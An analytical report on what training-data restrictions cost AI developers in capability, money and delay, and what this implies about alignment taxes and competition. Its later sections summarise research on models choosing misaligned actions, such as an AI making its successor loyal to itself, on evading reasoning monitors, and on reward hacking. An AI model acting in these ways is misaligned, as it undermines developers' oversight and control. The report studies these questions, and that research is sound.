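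The clearest example of legal pressure changing what a developer does involves books. In June 2025 William Alsup, a federal judge in California, ruled that Anthropic's training of its models on books was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed copying. He also ruled that the company could buy printed books and scan them, but had no right to build a permanent library from millions of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works.

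If each book has about 100,000 tokens, the settlement comes to about three cents per token. Ten trillion tokens at that price would cost around $300 billion. The settlement was compensation for piracy, not a market price for training rights, which would be much lower for most web pages. Still, the calculation shows why developers resist the idea that they must pay for all their training data.

The settlement may not have made Anthropic's models any less capable. The law made the text more expensive but did not keep it out of training, because the ruling left the company free to buy and scan the same books. Anthropic's 2026 summary lists "acquired physical texts" among the sources for Claude Opus 5.

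Other courts have set different limits. In February 2025 a federal court in Delaware ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to build a competing search tool. In June 2025 another judge in California, Vince Chhabria, ruled for Meta against a group of authors because they had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, but he added that training without permission would often be unlawful. That November, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics, while the High Court in London decided that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of the pictures used to train it. Developers can respond to the Munich decision and still keep the text in their training data by preventing memorisation, as the Apertus team tried to do.

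### Two explanations of what developers accept

One explanation for this record is that developers adopt restrictions that reduce capability only a little. Another is that they adopt restrictions when the law requires them to or when they fear being sued. The table lists the main cases.

| Restriction | Measured capability cost | Legal pressure | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train only on openly licensed text | 3.2 points in small paired runs, and a severe shortage of text for large models | Lawsuits over unlicensed text | Research projects such as Comma |
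| Make crawlers obey opt-outs | Not measured separately | EU duty | Common among large developers, with gaps |
| Delete old copies of pages that have since opted out | Close to zero on general tests, with a possible loss in medicine | Unclear | Apertus |
| Stop using pirated books | Not measured | $1.5 billion settlement | Anthropic bought physical texts |
| Remove sexual or highly toxic text | Small or undetectable with mild filters | Strong for child abuse material, weaker for the rest | Common |
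| Remove personal data | Not measured | Data protection law | Beam, Apertus |
| Remove a narrow range of hazardous text | Between nothing and about two points on MMLU | Weak, since developers can choose other safeguards | OpenAI, but not Anthropic's preferred method |
| Remove a broad area of science | Clear losses in nearby subjects | Weak | Anthropic declined |

Several cases fit both explanations, so they aren't evidence that either motive matters more. Obeying robots.txt when crawling probably reduces a model's capability only slightly, and European law also encourages it. Training only on openly licensed text reduces capability substantially, and developers have mostly been able to fight or settle the lawsuits without adopting it.

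Deleting old copies of opted-out pages is a more informative case. It appears to reduce capability about as little as any restriction in the table, and a list of the relevant websites is publicly available, but Apertus is the only large model in this record whose makers say they did it. If a small loss of capability were enough to persuade developers, more of them should have followed. The legal explanation fits this case better, because it is uncertain whether an objection made today applies to a copy made years ago. Apertus is also a public project that set out to be an example of compliance, so its choice is weak evidence of what a company would do. Companies also had little time to act on the measurements, which Fan's team published only in 2025.

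OpenAI used a hazard filter without a specific legal requirement, which suggests that developers don't restrict training data only for legal reasons. A small loss of capability also isn't enough to ensure that a developer adopts a filter. Anthropic's own experiment found no significant loss from a narrow filter, but the company still preferred other safeguards because it thought the filter achieved too little. The classifiers it chose use extra computation in every conversation and sometimes block legitimate requests. Developers evidently consider how much protection a restriction offers and what the alternatives are, as well as its drawbacks.

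The developers of the biological models Evo 2 and ESM3-open voluntarily left certain viral data out of training, although this makes such models less useful to virologists. Both models are open, so their developers could not rely on monitoring or refusals after release. The loss also affects few users and hardly changes the general scores people use to compare models.

No court or regulator has yet imposed a data restriction that clearly reduces capability. The books settlement comes closest, but Anthropic could replace the pirated copies with purchased ones. A court order to retrain a leading model without unlicensed text would come closer. So would a European decision that written terms of service count as opt-outs, because it could bar developers from using up to half of some web corpora, and they could not replace those pages by buying copies as they can with books.

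## What the measured costs imply about alignment taxes

Removing a small share of the training text probably sets a developer back by days or weeks in general ability, which is a low alignment tax. This doesn't show that the tax for aligning a model will be low, because filters remove knowledge, while most alignment work tries to change what a model does with the knowledge it has. A small average loss can also hide a large one in a single field, and developers who compete for customers may refuse even a small tax.

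### Forms of the tax

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lower performance, the expense of developing a safer model, and the delay before its release. These categories need to be divided further for data restrictions. A developer can often make up for lower scores with more training compute. Development expenses include staff time as well as compute. A model that gets worse in one field may lose customers in that field, even if its average score hardly changes.

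| Restriction | Main form of the tax | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Use only openly licensed text | Lower scores | Longer training did little to restore everyday common sense |
| Honour opt-outs | Labour | Staff have to collect and update robots.txt files for millions of sites |
| Replace pirated books with bought ones | Money and delay | Staff have to buy and scan the books |
| Remove toxic text with a strict filter | More compute | The model learns less from each training run |
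| Remove a narrow range of hazardous text | Labour | Building and testing the filter takes experts, but running it takes little compute |
| Remove a broad area of science | Lost customers in one field | Biologists and doctors get a worse model |
| Confine knowledge to removable parameters | More compute | Training on everything else becomes slower |

Labour is the hardest of these costs to measure, and it can exceed the cost of compute. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model in 2022 took less than 2% as much compute as training GPT-3. But *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* puts the whole development cost, including researchers, software and paid labellers, at roughly 5% to 20% of GPT-3's. The work took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its code and data. Hazard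 filters probably also take less work after the first time, since OpenAI could reuse the one it had built for GPT-4o, but studies of filtering seldom report staff time.

### Turning compute into delay

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. It places 179 models on a single scale using scores from 38 benchmarks, uses three families of Llama models to estimate how much capability extra compute adds, and attributes the rest of the progress to better methods.

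At that rate, a developer who needs more compute because of a restriction could instead wait for methods to improve:

delay in years = ln(compute needed with the restriction / compute needed without it) / ln(6)

If the restricted model needs 10% more compute, the delay is ln(1.1) / ln(6) = 0.053 years, or about 19 days. If it needs twice as much compute, the delay is about 4.6 months. A compute-equivalent cost of 10% makes the ratio 1 / 0.9 instead of 1.1, so the delay is slightly longer, at about 21 days.

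Few studies report their results in a form that allows this conversion. Shilov and colleagues do, but Rathi and Radford report the figure only for medicine, the subject they meant to remove. The toxicity figures below are rough estimates based on the models that Welbl's team trained in 2021.

| Restriction | Ability affected | Compute-equivalent cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | General knowledge | 5% | 10 days |
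| Weak biology filter | Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 15 days |
| Mildest toxicity filter | Predicting harmless text | 10–20% | 3–6 weeks |
| Selective gradient masking | Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 3 months |
| Strictest toxicity filter | Predicting harmless text | 55–65% | 5–7 months |
| Strict biology filter | Medicine, chemistry and environment | 67% | 7 months |

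The sixfold rate is very uncertain, with Ho's team giving a range from 1 to 50. At fiftyfold, needing 10% more compute would mean a delay of 9 days. At the bottom of the range, methods wouldn't improve, so waiting would never help. The estimate also assumes that progress is equally fast at every scale of training. It counts better training data as part of better methods, so a developer who can't use some of that data would catch up more slowly.

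Developers also increase their compute every year, so leading models improve faster than they would from better methods alone. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, leading models gained 0.55 points a year, of which better methods could account for about 0.30. Ten per cent more compute adds only 0.016 points, or about 11 days of progress at 0.55 points a year.

The conversion makes most sense for general ability. A better algorithm can learn more from the remaining text, but it can't recover facts about a virus that were only in the deleted papers. The delays in the table for medicine and chemistry are therefore too short wherever the loss comes from missing facts.

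### Earlier measurements of the tax from later training

Researchers first measured alignment taxes on finished models, by comparing scores before and after a change meant to improve the models' behavior. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) still defines the tax as the difference between those scores. Measuring this difference takes much less compute than measuring the capability lost to a data restriction, because the "before" model already exists.

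In 2021, the alignment tax seemed to shrink as models grew. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two Python programming tests, the prompt made small models noticeably worse but improved those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. It slightly lowered LAMBADA scores at every size, though formatting changes affected those scores far more. A prompt is a very light intervention, and Askell and colleagues warned that more intensive ones might reduce performance.

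When OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce answers that people preferred, the resulting model, InstructGPT, became worse at reading comprehension, common-sense completion and translation from French. Mixing some ordinary pretraining text into this stage removed most of this alignment tax. The model then beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on translation and two reading tests. On requests from customers, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so for most users the training was a net gain.

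The problem has returned in newer models that write out their reasoning. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that safety training after reasoning training lowered accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Teaching the models to refuse directly made them safer than training them on SafeChain, a set of safe answers with the reasoning written out, but it also lowered accuracy more. The paper concludes that the trade-off seems unavoidable when developers train for reasoning first and safety second.

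Later work has tried to avoid this safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning, and cites evidence that safety examples with shorter reasoning do less damage. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) instead rewards the model for safe behaviour that a program can check, using training examples of moderate difficulty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, finds that the evidence doesn't justify assuming a loss of usefulness, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. The size of the tax evidently depends on the method, as it does with data filters.

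### Changing what a model reads about AI

Most data restrictions concern copyright, abuse or dangerous knowledge. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested a restriction meant to improve alignment. The web contains many stories and papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power, and a model that has been told it is an AI may imitate those systems.

The team compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, the team used a word list to filter out most discussion of AI, along with unflattering portrayals of other intelligent non-humans. This removed 9.3% of the main pretraining data and 7.9% of the data for the final phase, which the team replaced by repeating other documents. The team trained two more models on the unfiltered text plus millions of documents written by language models, which made up about 1% of training.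 In one set of documents, AI systems behaved badly in high-stakes situations, and in the other they behaved well.

The researchers tested behaviour using 4,174 scenarios, written with the help of Claude Opus 4.5, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The added documents covered the scenarios based on articles but not those based on textbooks. The table gives behaviour before later training and general ability after it. The averages are calculated from the paper's rounded scores on seven tests.

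| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios | Average general score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 49.3 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 47.9 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | not given |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 44.7 |

Random guessing would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the unfiltered model had only a weak preference for good behaviour. Filtering strengthened that preference, and adding good examples strengthened it much more. The improvement on the textbook scenarios matters most, because the added documents did not cover those situations. The advantage also remained after later training. When the researchers then asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared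 with 34% for the unfiltered model.

The filter did little damage to general ability. MMLU stayed at 53%, and half of the small drop in the average score came from one test of how well a model handles individual letters. With only one run per model, the whole difference could be noise.

Adding text seems to have reduced capability more than removing it did. The model trained on good examples throughout lost 11 points on both PIQA and ARC Easy, which tests simpler science questions. On PIQA, that is more than two thirds of its score above chance. Tice and colleagues suspect that the new order of the training data caused part of the loss. They also tried adding the good examples only at the end of pretraining, in an extra billion tokens, half of them from new documents. This worked almost as well after later training (15.2% misaligned choices, against 13.2% for adding them throughout) and lowered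 the average score by only 1.9 points. But MMLU fell from 53% to 47%, a larger drop than any hazard filter caused in *Deep Ignorance*. Tice and colleagues call the tax minimal, which describes the filter better than the added text.

The behaviour test was also simple, since models only had to choose between two described actions. That is much easier than behaving well during a long task with real tools, which models of this size can't carry out. The good examples did not protect against a known failure in which a model trained on a narrow set of unsafe answers starts to misbehave in unrelated situations.

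### From cheap filters to cheap alignment

The measurements more strongly support the claim that developers can delete almost a tenth of their text with hardly any loss of capability than the claim that alignment needn't reduce capability much. An optimist could argue that the second claim follows from the first because deleting that text makes models safer.

Removing knowledge works when an ability depends on facts that a classifier can recognise, but deceiving an overseer depends mostly on planning and understanding people, which a useful assistant also needs to do. Rathi and Radford point out that even their medical filter identifies text about medicine, which is only a proxy for the text that gives a model medical ability. They expect their results to extend to filters against misalignment, such as one that removes material about how developers monitor a model's reasoning. Such a filter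 might deprive a model of tricks for evading oversight, but it wouldn't give the model better aims. Aims can also go wrong after pretraining, when a flawed reward teaches a model to pursue high scores instead of the intended goal, and filtering the pretraining text wouldn't prevent that.

The experiment by Tice's team is the closest available test of this step, and it only partly supports the optimist. Deleting text about AI improved the model's choices and barely lowered its general scores, but adding good examples improved the choices far more and lowered the scores further. Similarly, toxicity research found that models that had seen some abuse were easier to correct later.

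Any estimate of an alignment tax must also include how much safety the filtering adds. Anthropic rejected narrow hazard filters partly because they achieved too little. If adequate protection requires removing much of the biology from the training data, the relevant tax is the capability lost to that broader filter, and nobody has published a measurement of it for a large model.

Averages can also hide a large loss in one subject. MMLU has 57 subjects. If each counts equally and a filter lowers the virology score by 20 points, the average falls by only 0.35 points, which is too small to distinguish from noise. But a pharmaceutical company would notice, and if such customers provide 5% of a developer's revenue, the developer could lose all of that revenue while its average score appears unchanged.

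The models in these experiments were also small, and the results don't give a single rule for how alignment taxes change with size. The prompt that confused small models in 2021 helped large ones, which suggests that some taxes shrink as models grow. The tax from using only openly licensed text should grow, because larger models need more text than is available under open licenses. The tax from filtering out hazardous text could shrink, but only if larger models can recover the missing knowledge, which would also weaken the protection.

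### What competition changes

*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, since API customers can easily switch models. Its example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, although the products also differed in other ways.

A 10% increase in training compute looks easier to accept. The ten most capable models that Ho and colleagues compared in late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other, or roughly four months of progress. The 10% increase would put a developer 11 days behind, which would seldom change its position much. But ten safety measures that each required 10% more compute would together multiply the total by 2.6 and put the developer about three and a half months behind, enough to move it from the front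 of that group to near the back.

Whether a delay matters depends on the kind of competition. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) distinguishes contests that reward the best system, the cheapest or the earliest. Kokotajlo imagines a case in which the first AI to reach a certain level rapidly improves itself and gains a decisive advantage. In that case, a project whose system was twice as capable and half the price would still lose if it arrived 100 days later. At a sixfold yearly rate of progress, a 100-day delay is equivalent to needing 63% more compute, so a strict filter could decide such a race. If AI instead spreads gradually through the economy over decades, a 100-day delay hardly matters, but a permanent difference in price or quality does. Kokotajlo thinks the gains from cutting ethical corners may be small, in which case they would matter only under extremely intense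 competition.

Developers can accept a much larger alignment tax when their rivals face it too. If only one developer honours opt-outs, it gives up text that its competitors keep, but a law that binds all of them leaves their relative positions about the same. Such laws are still rare. Bengio and colleagues found in early 2026 that most efforts to manage AI risks were voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices compulsory. Even under a universal rule, customers get a weaker product.

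Some uses of AI involve little competition. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers AI systems that do alignment research, whose results developers have good reason to share. If that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a tax of 1,000% would raise the cost to only 11%. A laboratory could therefore use a heavily filtered model for this research even if the model was far too inefficient to sell, provided the filter had not removed the knowledge the research needed.
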